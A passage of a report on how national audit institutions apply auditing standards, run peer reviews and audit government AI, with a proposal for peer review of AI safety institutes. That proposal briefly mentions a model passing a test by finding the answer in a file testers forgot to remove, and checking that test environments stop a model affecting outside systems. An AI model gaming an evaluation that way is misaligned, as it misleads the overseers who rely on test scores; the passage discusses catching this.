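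| Audit practice overall | 25% | 16% | 48% |
| Skills and management of the audit team | 37% | 33% | 46% |
| Quality control of individual audits | 51% | 39% | 44% |

In financial auditing, the share of audit institutions that met the benchmark was 45 percentage points lower for their audits than for their manuals. The gap was 36 points for compliance audits and 22 for performance audits. Planning was the weakest stage, or tied for weakest, in all three types of audit. A team that has not worked out where errors are likely may gather sound evidence about the wrong payments.

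In the survey, 80 per cent of institutions reported that they gave reasonable assurance, the highest level an audit can offer, in all their financial audits. The survey and the assessments cover different groups, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 25 per cent from the assessments. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many institutions gave parliaments more assurance than their files supported.

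Institutions also described their own work more favourably than assessors did on other questions. Among those that conduct financial audits, 68 per cent reported auditing at least three quarters of the financial statements they received, but the assessments put the figure at 46 per cent. Separate assessments of public financial management, known as PEFA, gave a result similar to the assessors'. The share meeting the benchmark for compliance audit coverage of government was 55 per cent in the survey and 23 per cent in the assessments. Anyone checking whether AI safety institutes follow their joint guidance could likewise ask them or read their test records, and the auditors' experience suggests that the answers could differ by a factor of two.

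The courts of accounts are at an earlier stage with INTOSAI-P 50, the separate principles for their judicial work. About a fifth of respondents had judicial powers, and 42 per cent of those had principles or standards that they considered consistent with INTOSAI-P 50, up from 28 per cent in the 2020 report. Another 42 per cent had standards that were inconsistent with it or that they had never compared with it. These percentages cover only about 30 institutions, so decisions by a few of them could account for the rise.

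### Why adoption runs ahead of practice

Only 37 per cent of institutions told IDI that their staff were adequate in both number and skills. The figure was 11 per cent among small island developing states and 47 per cent elsewhere. In the assessments, team skills and audit practice were both strongest in performance auditing and weakest in compliance auditing, so the two go together to some extent. According to the 2023 report's summary, 47 per cent of institutions also reported insufficient financial resources.

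Shortages of staff and skills cannot fully explain the missing steps, though. More than 40 per cent of institutions in high-income countries also called their staff inadequate in number, skills or both, and few public bodies would say in a survey that they had enough staff. Some of the missing steps also require little work. An office with twelve auditors may be unable to carry out every procedure in the standards, but it can write a short plan for introducing them and record why it chose to audit one ministry before another. Yet 41 per cent of institutions had no documented risk assessment to support their choice of bodies for compliance audits.

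A related explanation is that the standards are too demanding for small offices, since the same requirements apply to institutions of every size. In Europe, 87 per cent of institutions run their own training programmes for financial auditors, compared with 28 per cent in the Pacific and 26 per cent in the Caribbean, where many offices are small. IDI's 2020 report also suggested that combining several types of audit in one engagement makes the standards harder to meet, and small offices have an obvious reason to combine them.

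However, the burden of the standards does not explain the overall pattern. Financial audits have by far the longest standards, which were borrowed from the accounting profession, but compliance audits have worse results even though INTOSAI's requirements for them are much shorter. The burden probably matters most in the smallest institutions.

Sociologists offer an explanation that does not depend on capacity. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from their daily work, which they called decoupling. Decoupling lets an organisation look proper without changing how its staff work, and it lasts longer if nobody inspects that work closely. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) applied the idea to auditing, describing how an organisation can satisfy its auditors through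 a special unit or a set of documents while the rest of the organisation carries on as before. The same can happen inside an audit office that has a model manual but whose audit files show the same work as before.

In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell added an explanation of why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other, a process they called institutional isomorphism. They wrote that organisations may conform because a body they depend on expects it, because they are uncertain and copy others that seem successful, or because their staff share a professional training. All three pressures could apply to audit institutions. A donor may prefer to support an office that uses recognised standards, a new office may copy an established one, and auditors everywhere learn much the same methods.

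This theory fits several of IDI's findings: very different institutions nearly all adopted the standards, few had plans to implement them, and their manuals were better than their audits. IDI also found that direct adoption of the compliance standards was more common in poorer countries. Those countries may feel more pressure to conform, or they may find it cheaper to adopt a complete set of standards than to write one.

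Other findings fit less well with the view that audit manuals are mostly for show. English-speaking Africa has the highest rate of direct adoption, and it is also among the regions where institutions most often audit enough of the financial statements they receive. Dozens of institutions have opened their files to assessors. Most institutions in developing countries also sought and received outside help with their audits.

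On balance, decoupling describes the gap well, but the evidence that institutions adopted the standards to gain legitimacy is weaker. The survey figures do not show why they adopted them, and many heads of audit institutions may have voted for the standards sincerely and then found the work harder than expected. The most plausible explanation is that adoption brings immediate recognition and requires little, while implementation is expensive and hardly anyone outside the office can see whether it has happened. Shortages of staff and money then determine how wide the gap becomes. IDI has not managed to separate the causes statistically. After the 2020 report, it looked for links between institutions' performance and their independence, levels of democracy and civil liberties, but the small sample and the nature of the survey data made it hard to establish direct causes.

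### Is it only a matter of time?

IDI reads the figures more charitably. It calls implementation a "long-term change process" and does not expect a survey every three years to capture improvements in audit practice. This is reasonable up to a point, because an institution has to rewrite its manual, train its staff and complete several annual audits before its files show improvement. Members also promised to implement the framework only in 2010.

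The trend so far gives this argument limited support. Between the 2020 and 2023 reports, the share of institutions that had adopted the ISSAIs rose from 86 to 97 per cent, but the share meeting the benchmark for reporting on financial audits stayed at 35 per cent. For compliance audits, the share with high-quality practice was under 20 per cent in the 2020 report and 16 per cent in the 2023 report. IDI concluded that audit practice does not improve materially over such short periods.

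Institutions made more progress on the systems they need before their audits can improve. The share with no arrangements for monitoring audit quality fell from 39 to 28 per cent. Quality control of individual compliance audits rose by eight points in the assessments, slightly more than the five to seven points that IDI treats as a sign of improvement in a sample this small. Better quality control may lead to better audits later, so these changes are consistent with slow implementation, but they are equally consistent with institutions continuing to add formal systems faster than they change their work.

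The available data can hardly settle the matter. Many institutions have had only one assessment under the Performance Measurement Framework, and IDI pools assessments from different years, so the global figures would change slowly even if recently assessed institutions had improved a lot. A proper test would assess the same institutions again after five or ten years. The results may become harder to interpret, though, because a change in scores could reflect a change in the scoring. IDI reports that the 2025 congress endorsed a new version of the framework.

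Time alone is a weak explanation for the missing plans, because an institution that expects implementation to take fifteen years needs a plan more than one that expects to finish next year.

### What support has achieved

IDI offers audit institutions training, help with their internal systems and long-term support for individual countries. Its main training for individuals is a professional qualification, Professional Education for SAI Auditors. IDI's *Professional SAIs* (2026) reports that 565 auditors had qualified by the end of 2025, most of them in performance or financial auditing. Qualified auditors know the standards, but their managers may not let them work differently. IDI wanted seven institutions to have made the qualification part of their own staff development by the end of 2025, and knew of four that had.

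IDI has also helped more than 40 institutions set up systems for managing audit quality, and it counted 28 that had strengthened theirs, against a target of 20. This work addresses one of the clearest weaknesses described in the 2023 report. An office that regularly reviews its own files does not have to wait years for an outside assessment to learn that its auditors are skipping a required step.

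Some of the most useful lessons come from trying out methods in real audits. Timor-Leste's audit institution wrote a financial audit manual in line with the ISSAIs, tested it on a pilot audit and refined the method as a result. The institution in Laos completed its pilot audit and issued the report but had still not finished its manual. Institutions usually adopt a standard and write a manual before trying to change their audits. In a programme for six institutions in Asia and the Pacific, auditors instead tried out new ways of planning and conducting performance audits before their offices changed the official methodology. Four pilot reports were complete by the end of 2025, and IDI found that this approach built confidence and showed whether the reforms were practical.

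Outside help had limits in the same programme. Heads of institutions supported the reforms, but their offices struggled to find staff to carry them out, and having a separate strategy for each reform made it hard to track them all together. In its own list of risks, IDI gives its highest rating, for both likelihood and impact, to the risk that an institution's leaders will not support the changes they agreed to.

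Progress is slowest where basic conditions are missing. South Sudan's audit chamber had a backlog of financial audits going back to 2011 and worked largely on paper. *Leaving No SAI Behind* (Matte, 2026) reports that the chamber has reduced the backlog and begun to move to digital methods since IDI started supporting it in 2017. Matte manages such work for IDI, so is not a neutral observer, but the example shows that some institutions are still far from having detailed auditing standards as their main concern.

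IDI publishes its results against targets, and it reports that the number of cases in which its support had improved an institution's capacity for sound auditing rose from 58 in 2023 to 174 in 2025. Cases in which its support had improved what institutions produced rose only from 45 to 57. The 57 consist of 49 audit reports issued with IDI's help and eight institutions that reported better on the effects of their audits. Improvements in output naturally come later than gains in capacity, and IDI usually measures them when a project ends. But neither figure measures what share of an institution's audits meets the ISSAIs, and IDI has no comparison group of similar institutions that received no help.

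According to global figures, most audit institutions in developing countries received outside support for each type of audit between 2020 and 2022, and about as many had received it in the previous three years, yet audit practice barely changed. Practice might have got worse without the help. The record suggests that outside support can help an institution build its systems and complete better individual audits, but nobody has shown that it brings most of an institution's work up to the standard.

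This support may shrink. Sweden signed a new three-year agreement with IDI in 2025, but IDI still forecast a deficit of 15 million Norwegian kroner, roughly a tenth of its 2026 budget, in each of 2027 and 2028. In March 2026 its board decided to cut back activities where necessary and to charge for some training, with institutions in rich countries paying the full cost. Audit institutions also help each other directly, often by sending their own staff, and this has declined more sharply. In IDI's 2017 report, 87 institutions said they had provided such help. The number fell to 71 for 2017 to 2019 and to 42 for 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic restricted travel. Half of the institutions that provide this help need outside money to do so.

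## How does peer review among audit institutions work, and what does it achieve?

An audit institution that wants an outside opinion on its work can invite colleagues from other countries to do a peer review. It agrees on the questions with them, opens its offices to them for about two weeks, and receives a report that it does not have to publish or act on. Many reports contain useful advice, and some are blunt. But by 2016 most institutions had never had a review, and reviewers seldom return to see whether anything changed.

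### From request to follow-up

INTOSAI's members first adopted guidelines for these reviews in 2010. The current version, *Peer Review Guidelines* (GUID 1900, 2019), is optional guidance. A review may cover one or more parts of an institution's organisation or work, and both sides take part voluntarily. Peers can also use the Performance Measurement Framework, but a review does not have to produce scores.

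An institution that wants a peer review must first decide on the review's purpose. It may want assurance that its auditors follow the standards, advice on a particular method, or more credibility with parliament. The guidelines suggest a self-assessment, so that the institution can start correcting faults before the reviewers arrive. They also warn that an institution hoping for confirmation may not welcome criticism, particularly in a published report.

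An institution can start looking for reviewers two years before the review. It considers their experience, their languages and any conflict of interest, such as past consulting work for the institution. A court of accounts might choose another court because it knows the procedures, or a parliamentary audit office because it would question them. The guidelines advise against reciprocal reviews, in which two institutions review each other, because outsiders may doubt their objectivity. Team members act in a personal capacity, so their home institutions do not formally approve the findings.

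The parties then sign a memorandum of understanding. It sets out the scope, the criteria and the timetable, and may also cover these points:

- who pays for travel and translation
- which documents the reviewers may see and how they must protect them
- how the institution can comment on the draft
- whether anyone will publish the report

Each institution can bear its own costs, the host can pay the reviewers' expenses, or a donor can contribute.

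The team draws up a detailed plan and an outline of the report before the visit. On site, the reviewers read manuals and interview staff and outsiders, and they may trace a procedure from start to finish. They do not normally assess the quality of individual audits, and if they do examine audit files, they take a sample. They need less proof than auditors do, and can often rely on what people tell them without testing it.

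At the end of the visit, the reviewers discuss their observations with the institution and later send it a draft. The institution may reply in writing and explain why it rejects a recommendation. INTOSAI considers publication good practice but leaves the decision to the reviewed institution, which also decides how far to follow the advice. The institution can report on its progress each year and invite the same team back after one to three years.

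### How often reviews take place

INTOSAI's *Peer review survey 2016* (2016) counted 91 reviews between 1999 and 2015, or about 5.4 a year. INTOSAI's *Peer review survey 2017* (2017) listed 107 completed or planned reviews up to 2017, with the same yearly average. INTOSAI had about 194 members at the time, so at that rate each would be reviewed about once every 36 years.

However, reviews became more common over the period. Of the 91 reviews, 51 took place in the four years from 2012 to 2015, and at that pace each institution would be reviewed about every 15 years on average. Reviews were also spread unevenly among institutions. Even counting planned reviews, only 64 institutions, about a third of the membership, had been on the list since 1999, and 11 of those appeared three or more times.

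By 2017, 57 institutions, or 29.4 per cent of the members, had served as reviewers. The Netherlands had done so 23 times, Sweden 22, Norway 20 and the United Kingdom 18. European institutions accounted for 149 of the 209 engagements that the survey assigned to a region. On average, six auditors from three or four institutions took part in a review, and the team spent 14 days on site.

These counts cover only the reviews that INTOSAI's subcommittee on peer reviews knew about, so the true number could be higher. INTOSAI's *Peer review survey 2015* (2015) had replies from 72 of 177 institutions, or 41 per cent. The response rate for 2019 was only 10 per cent, the lowest ever, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Peer Review Subcommittee Shares 2019 Global Survey Results* (2019). The fall may partly reflect a longer mailing list. The subcommittee wrote to nearly 480 people in 2019, so a 10 per cent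 response is about 48 replies, the same number as in 2017. The 2019 survey also found that institutions with two reviews typically had them eight to ten years apart, and that follow-ups were very rare.

### Seven reviews of independence

The Austrian court of audit and the Austrian Development Agency started the largest coordinated peer review project described here because many audit institutions had reported interference with their independence (INTOSAI, 2024). The agency paid for a substantial part of it. Between January and April 2016, auditors from Austria, the Bahamas, Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Japan and Moldova reviewed the audit institutions of Albania, Bhutan, Ecuador, Ethiopia, Trinidad and Tobago, Tunisia and Vanuatu.

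INTOSAI's *Cross-cutting Report Peer Reviews on Independence* (2016) compares peer reviews of seven audit institutions without naming the countries. All seven institutions answered the same questionnaire, based on the eight principles of the Mexico Declaration. The review teams also interviewed members of the legislature and the executive, and outsiders such as the World Bank. The smallest institution had 12 staff and the largest 2,121. All seven countries' constitutions contained rules on the institution's independence, but only five of the seven heads were immune from prosecution for their official acts, and two belonged to the executive branch.

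The reviews also recorded what happened under those rules. One country had a legal procedure for removing the head of its audit institution and gave the head immunity, yet it removed two heads, in 2011 and 2014. Another went four years without an officially appointed head. Comparing only the statutes would not have revealed either fact. OECD/IDI likewise stress that working relationships, professional norms and trust can strengthen or weaken legal protection.

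INTOSAI's *Lessons Learnt Peer Reviews on Independence* (2016) describes the project's practical problems. The project took about 15 months from the selection of reviewers to the final reports. It involved 20 Austrian reviewers and six colleagues from the regions, whose local knowledge made the reviewed institutions more willing to accept suggestions. But one of the six contributed nothing to the report after the visit, citing other work. Another did not speak the agreed working language, so that review ran in three languages. Security concerns cut one visit from two weeks to one, and the team struggled to match the depth of the other reviews.

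The teams also found it hard to apply the same standard uniformly. They had a glossary in German and English but still used different terms, which made extra work for the editors. The Mexico Declaration calls for laws that set minimum requirements for audit reports, but INTOSAI had not specified how detailed those laws should be. To keep the seven reports consistent, the project assigned each principle to one team leader, who was responsible for it in every report. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions because institutions could explain how a rule operated in practice.

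At the end of one visit, 20 to 30 people came to hear the findings. The reviewers suspected that the large audience made the head of the institution less willing to discuss critical points. INTOSAI suggests offering a separate private meeting.

Each institution controlled the publication of its report, and Albania's put INTOSAI's *Peer Review on the Independence of the State Supreme Audit of Albania* (2016) on its website. The project's published lessons cover how to run reviews and do not show whether any of the seven countries later strengthened its auditor's independence. The Austrian Development Agency's *INTOSAI Peer Reviews on Independence* states that the goal was for the institutions to "show concrete commitment to take action", which is much easier than changing the law. An audit institution cannot amend the constitution, so the reviewers' most important recommendations may have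 depended on people who had not asked for the review.

### The US Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit institution of the United States, is one of the few that must undergo peer review. The requirement comes from the Yellow Book auditing standards, which GAO itself issues. They require a review at least once every three years, according to GAO's *2013 Peer Review Results Final Report* (2014).

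Norway led the most recent review on GAO's list, with a team of nine reviewers from Norway, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden. They made two two-week visits in early 2023 and reported that September. Their main task, according to GAO's *International Peer Review of the Performance and Financial Audit Practices* (2023), was to determine whether GAO's quality control system was well designed and whether its staff had followed it in 2022.

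The reviewers went well beyond what is normally expected under GUID 1900. They read the files of 24 performance audits and three financial audits, and for three of the performance audits they examined the evidence behind the key findings. They attended meetings where senior managers decided on new audits and checked the progress of current ones. They also interviewed audit teams and congressional staff.

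GAO received a "pass". As DCAA, the US Defense Department's contract audit agency, explains, the other possible ratings are "pass with deficiencies" and "fail". The reviewers made suggestions in three areas:

- GAO should tell Congress more about when it expects to begin work that it has accepted but not started.
- It should document roles more clearly in its audit of the federal government's consolidated accounts.
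- It should keep working on how its reports present their criteria and refer to related reports.

The second point concerns an audit report signed by the same official who had reviewed its quality. At GAO, the senior executive who directs an audit usually signs the report, and a different one checks the work. The reviewers found that the people involved understood their roles, and they asked GAO to record why one official had done both.

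The team also followed up on seven suggestions from the 2013 and 2016 reviews and concluded that GAO had done enough to close them all. Five concerned the clarity and communication of GAO's reports. In response, GAO had employed more communication specialists, added four writing courses and asked outside experts to comment on its publications. These improvements are modest, and GAO might have made some of them anyway, but they are among the clearest evidence that an institution responded to its reviewers.

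GAO's *Peer Review* lists six reviews covering years from 2004 to 2022, all with clean results. The years covered were three years apart until 2016, then six. Norway was also responsible for the 2011 and 2014 reports, according to an archived version of GAO's *Peer Review* and the 2014 report. These results don't show how serious a weakness would have to be for reviewers to give a lower rating, though GAO may well deserve its record.

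### Four reviews of the EU's auditor

The European Court of Auditors, the European Union's external auditor, has had four peer reviews, and they were more critical. In 2008 a team from Austria, Canada, Norway and Portugal found that the court had suitable standards and that the reports the team examined rested on sufficient evidence. But the team also described a "silo type" structure, uneven practice among the audit groups and late special reports. The court had assessed itself beforehand, and the reviewers thought its action plan already covered the most significant points.

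The second review looked at performance audits and at what the court had done about the first review's recommendations. According to Public Finance Focus' *European auditors urged to improve value-for-money examinations* (2014), the review found that habits from compliance auditing still influenced the performance audits, which took around two years each. It also found that some recommendations were too vague.

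The third, the European Court of Auditors' *International Peer Review* (2020), assessed the court's strategy. Reviewers from Estonia, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States found that the court's members disagreed about its mission. The action plan had no annual indicators for its goals, so it was unclear how the court could measure progress. The agreed scope excluded the quality of the court's audits.

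The European Court of Auditors chose three subjects for the fourth review: its audits of the EU's pandemic recovery fund, its use of digital tools and its relations with the bodies it audits. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Peer review of the European Court of Auditors* reports that the Swiss-led team made 14 recommendations. The reviewers considered the audits of the fund valuable, but found limited resources and an apparent lack of management support were holding back data analysis. They also wanted tighter deadlines and less duplication in the checking of draft reports. The court's president replied in May 2025 that the court would streamline some of these procedures.

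Slow or poorly timed audits came up in three of the four reviews, over about sixteen years, although the fourth team mentioned the court's major efforts to make its procedures more efficient. The reviews differ in scope, so they cannot be used to measure exactly how much the court improved. But they show that an institution can accept criticism, act on it and still have part of the problem many years later.

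### Learning, credibility and pressure to improve

Learning is the best-evidenced benefit of peer review. Participants in INTOSAI's surveys valued the ideas they gained, although they had chosen to take part in the reviews. The reviewers also learn. The Austrian project concluded that long-established institutions can learn from younger ones that have organised themselves by current standards. GAO's reviewers listed six practices that others could copy, including weekly meetings where GAO's senior executives consider possible audits.

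A good review can also help an institution answer its critics, and INTOSAI's *Peer Reviews or "Who audits the auditor?"* gives criticism as one reason to volunteer. In the United States, GAO presents its peer review results as assurance to Congress and the public that they can trust its work. In Norway, auditors from the EU's court, Finland and Austria had given the national audit office "pretty good marks" before several state leaders attacked its head in 2012, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Auditor General fends off critics* (2012). But Norway had itself helped review the EU's court in 2008, alongside Austria. There is no sign that this influenced the later review, but a sceptical politician could have raised it.

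The reviewed institution also controls whether the report is published, which limits how much credibility a review can give. In 2016 the subcommittee's online library held reports from about 52 of the 91 known reviews, not counting translations. Institutions may have published others elsewhere, but the missing reports may be less favourable than those in the library.

The evidence that reviews put pressure on institutions to improve is weaker. Reviewers can't enforce their recommendations, and they rarely return. GAO is an exception because it knows another team will come and ask about the last team's suggestions. Expecting another review probably puts more pressure on an institution than the report itself does.

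### Does peer review need consent?

An audit institution with serious problems can avoid review by never asking for one. If it does ask, it can keep its weakest work out of the scope. Its reviewers come from a fairly small professional circle and may need its help or goodwill later, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. If they do criticise it, it can keep the report private and not act on it.

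The record partly supports this. Most institutions had not had a review by 2016, and the third review of the EU's court left out the quality of its audits. But some of the seven institutions in the Austrian project had obvious weaknesses, and South Sudan's and Iraq's are also among those with published reports. The reviews of the EU's court show that colleagues can be direct, at least about management and strategy.

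The main argument for consent is that it gives reviewers access. INTOSAI cannot order a member to open its files, and an inspection imposed by a government could threaten the independence that auditors need. INTOSAI therefore bases the voluntary principle on the Mexico Declaration. Staff may also speak more openly to colleagues who cannot punish them. If bad reports led to penalties, institutions would have more reason to hide problems or refuse reviews.

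This is a good argument for inviting reviewers and against penalties, but a weaker one for letting the institution decide each time whether to have a review, what to include and whether to publish. GAO's rules show that an institution can commit in advance to regular reviews with a fixed central question and still agree the practical terms with its peers. Indonesia's audit institution and some in the Pacific have similar obligations. GAO's *Establishing and Maintaining a System of Quality Management* (2025) shows that the 2024 edition of the Yellow Book kept peer review. A standing commitment to review keeps most of the benefits of consent and removes the easiest ways to avoid scrutiny.

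### What a review of an AI safety institute could examine

AI safety institutes could use much the same procedure to review each other. The annex to GUID 1900 contains questions on independence, resources, ethics, methods and reporting, and many of them would need little adaptation for AI safety institutes. For example, an audit institution has to say whether it is free to decide the content and timing of its reports. An AI safety institute could answer the same question about its dealings with developers and its own government.

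The reviewers could start with the test code. They might rerun part of an earlier evaluation to see whether the saved code reproduces the reported result, and check by hand whether the scoring program marks answers correctly. They could also look at how much effort the institute made to elicit the model's full capabilities.

Reviewers could use the logs, which record what the model wrote and did during a test, to check whether its score reflects its ability. A model may fail a task because a tool broke, or pass because it found the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove. Reading the logs for a random sample of successes and failures would catch some of these errors.

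On security, reviewers could check who has access to unreleased models and hazardous test questions, and whether the test environment prevents a model from affecting outside systems. On reporting, they could compare the institute's internal results with what it published or told ministers. They could also check what the developer asked the institute to change and whether the report disclosed limits on the testers' access.

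A peer review of an AI safety institute should examine individual evaluations, even though GUID 1900 normally leaves individual audits out of peer reviews. Auditors have had decades to agree on what a sound procedure looks like, so a working quality system is some evidence that the audits are sound. Methods for testing AI models are much newer, and an institute could follow its procedures perfectly and still run a test that measures the wrong thing. The review of GAO, which combined a check of the whole system with a sample of files, is therefore a better model than the review of the EU court's strategy.

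Confidentiality would be the main difficulty. An institute's agreement with a developer may forbid the institute from showing test records to foreign officials, and some results may be state secrets. The first reviews could cover evaluations of models that anyone can download, which involve fewer company secrets. For other models, reviewers with security clearance could read the records on site without taking copies. The memorandum of understanding would also need to specify what a reviewer from a regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, may do with evidence that a company has broken the law.

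The Network has only ten members, so it would have to plan the teams carefully to avoid reciprocal reviews. On a three-year cycle like GAO's, it would need three or four reviews a year. If each matched the auditors' average of six reviewers on site for 14 days, the Network would need about 280 reviewer-days a year, plus time for preparation and writing. Larger institutes could probably provide most of that time, but the Network would then risk depending on a few reviewers, as the auditors do.

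## How have audit institutions built shared methods for auditing AI?

Audit institutions have built their methods for auditing AI mainly by borrowing from one another. Five of them published a joint white paper in 2020. The Dutch institution then published its own framework and applied it to nine government algorithms, and the Norwegian institution combined the white paper and the Dutch framework to audit AI in central government. In March 2026, twelve institutions, including courts of accounts, published a parallel audit of how well their governments had prepared for AI. INTOSAI has not turned this work into a standard. These audits all examine how governments manage and use AI, whereas AI safety institutes test what the most advanced models can do.

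### A white paper by five institutions

Some government systems use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past examples. A tax office might train a model on old tax returns to predict which new ones contain errors. An auditor cannot check whether such a model is lawful and reliable simply by reading its rules, because no official wrote them.

The audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a white paper for public auditors on auditing machine learning. The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020) dates it to 24 November 2020, and the five updated it in 2023. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, describes it as the first internationally agreed paper of its kind. The five drew on their audits of ordinary software projects,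 pilot audits of machine learning and published research. The largest legal difference among INTOSAI's members is whether they have judicial powers. None of the five does, so they did not have to deal with that difference.

The paper's main tool is an audit catalogue, which lists risks and suggests how to audit them. An accompanying spreadsheet lets auditors build a questionnaire for a particular case. The table gives examples of the risks and the evidence auditors can ask for. It is based largely on *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* by Beckstrom, a data scientist at Norway's audit institution.

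| Subject | What can go wrong | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | The agency has no clear goal, or nobody can maintain the model after the consultants leave | A stated purpose, and staff who understand the model |
| Data | Developers test the model on the examples it learned from, or use more personal data than they need | Separate data for training and testing, and reasons for using personal data |
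| Model development | Nobody can reproduce the model or explain why the agency chose it | Well-commented code, records of the hardware and software, and comparisons with other models |
| Fairness | The model repeats or amplifies a bias in the data | Results for different groups of people |

Testing a model on its own training examples makes it look better than it is. The model may have learned patterns in those examples that do not recur in new cases, a problem known as overfitting. An auditor can detect the risk by asking which data the developers used at each stage.

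Many of the problems come from how agencies divide the work. The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that developers often focus on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who will use the model almost never develop it themselves, and they may not tell the developers what they require.

Beckstrom argues that auditors can audit much of an AI system's development without specialist knowledge, because the work resembles auditing any other project. This is true of questions about goals, contracts and staff, but rebuilding a model or testing it against alternatives takes someone who knows machine learning.

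### Comparing error rates between two groups

Auditors can test for unfair treatment by counting a model's mistakes separately for each group. The National Audit Office of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which builds on the white paper, gives the example of comparing how many women and men a system incorrectly selects for a check.

Suppose a tax office uses a model to decide which returns its staff should examine. The figures below are invented.

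| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All returns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Returns with errors | 200 | 100 |
| Returns with errors that the model selects | 160 | 80 |
| Correct returns | 800 | 900 |
| Correct returns that the model selects | 80 | 40 |

The model is right about 1,820 of the 2,000 returns, or 91 per cent, which might satisfy a developer. But among people whose returns were correct, it selects 10 per cent of women (80 of 800) and 4.4 per cent of men (40 of 900), so a woman who made no mistake is more than twice as likely to face a check as a man who made none.

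Other calculations from the same table make the model look fair. It finds 80 per cent of the returns with errors in both groups. Of the people it selects, two thirds really did make an error, again in both groups. All three measures cannot be equal in this case. If *p* is the share of returns with errors, *d* the share of those that the model finds and *v* the share of selected returns that really contain errors, then:

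share of correct returns wrongly selected = *d* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

If *d* is 0.8 and *v* is two thirds for everyone, the result is 10 per cent when *p* is 0.2 and 4.4 per cent when *p* is 0.1. As long as women's returns contain errors more often than men's and the model makes some wrong selections, at most two of the three measures can be equal for women and men.

The Norwegian auditors acknowledge that a system often cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They chose to compare groups because the results are easy to calculate and to relate to discrimination law, and because Norway's equality ombud does the same in its guidelines. A gap like the one in the example does not prove unlawful discrimination, but the tax office should have to explain it.

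Deleting gender from the data would not have solved the tax office's problem, because a model can infer gender from related facts, such as a vocational education that mostly women or mostly men take. Auditors can also change only the gender in a person's record and see whether the model's output changes, although related facts complicate this test too.

Getting the data may be harder than doing the arithmetic. A tax office usually learns whether a return was correct only by examining it, and it mostly examines the returns the model selected. To fill in the whole table, it would also have to examine a random sample of the rest.

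### The Dutch framework and nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit published its own framework in January 2021, two months after the white paper. Public concern about government algorithms was high at the time. In February 2020, judges had ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a fraud detection system, unacceptably infringed citizens' privacy, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms*.

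The auditors first had to define their terms. According to Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, lawyers, IT specialists and data scientists gave different meanings to words such as "bias" and even "algorithm". The Netherlands Court of Audit brought together people from government, universities and audit organisations to agree on definitions for the project.

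The framework has five parts: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. It covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning. The auditors took many of the criteria from existing sources, including EU data protection law and the European Commission's ethics guidelines. They found the part on models and data hardest to write because it covers most of the new technology. They tried the framework on three working algorithms, ranging from a simple decision tree to a neural network for facial recognition, and found they could use it to assess the risks of all three.

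For its full audit of May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms in use. It looked for systems that affected citizens and businesses, carried a high risk of irresponsible use and came from different areas of government. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

The three algorithms that met the basic requirements matched traffic fines to number plates, checked benefit payments and decided whether people were medically fit to drive, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). So an algorithm whose decisions had real consequences for people could still pass.

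Three organisations failed on several counts. The police did not check for bias in the system they used to forecast where and when incidents were likely. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. That office and the migration directorate had also outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the suppliers on who was responsible for what.

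Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This was the most common failing, and an auditor with no knowledge of machine learning could have found it, which supports Beckstrom's view of how much generalists can do.

In response to the audit, the state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. But the court found the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. The auditors also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left officials with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

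In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations for its report *Focus on AI in central government*. The organisations reported 433 AI systems, but had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. Only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. The court also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk. The survey does not show whether the six organisations that failed in 2022 had improved, but careful risk assessment had not become normal practice across government.

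### Norway combines the two frameworks

Norway's auditors had helped write the white paper, but for their own audit they also used the Dutch framework because it covered simpler systems. They grouped the questions from both documents under the principles in Norway's national AI strategy, such as privacy, equal treatment and transparency. The government had adopted these principles itself, so the auditors could use them as criteria without imposing foreign ones.

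They also added a way of scoring. Each answer is rated low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point, and the average for each principle becomes a percentage. The auditors called the result an "activity level", since some systems need less work on a given principle than others. A reader still needs to see the individual answers, because the average can hide a serious gap. An agency that scored high on five of the six questions on equal treatment, but had never examined whether its system discriminated, would still get 83 per cent.

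The National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024) covers 2018 to 2023. The auditors surveyed around 200 agencies, collected details of nearly 200 AI systems and studied four closely. These four belonged to the tax administration, the labour inspectorate, the public service pension fund and a hospital that used AI in cancer diagnosis.

Fewer than half of the agencies had any experience with AI. Those that did paid more attention to security and privacy than to equal treatment and explaining results. In the four close studies, no one had analysed whether the system worked equally well for different groups of people. The project teams relied on the system applying the same calculation to everyone and on a human making the final decision. The auditors did not accept this as sufficient. As the invented tax example shows, applying the same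 calculation to everyone can still produce twice as many false alarms for one group.

The four cases are too few to represent the whole government, but the broader survey had similar results. Fewer than half of the agencies whose systems used personal data had used written guidelines on testing the output for bias. The auditors called the responsible ministry's efforts "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three grades of criticism.

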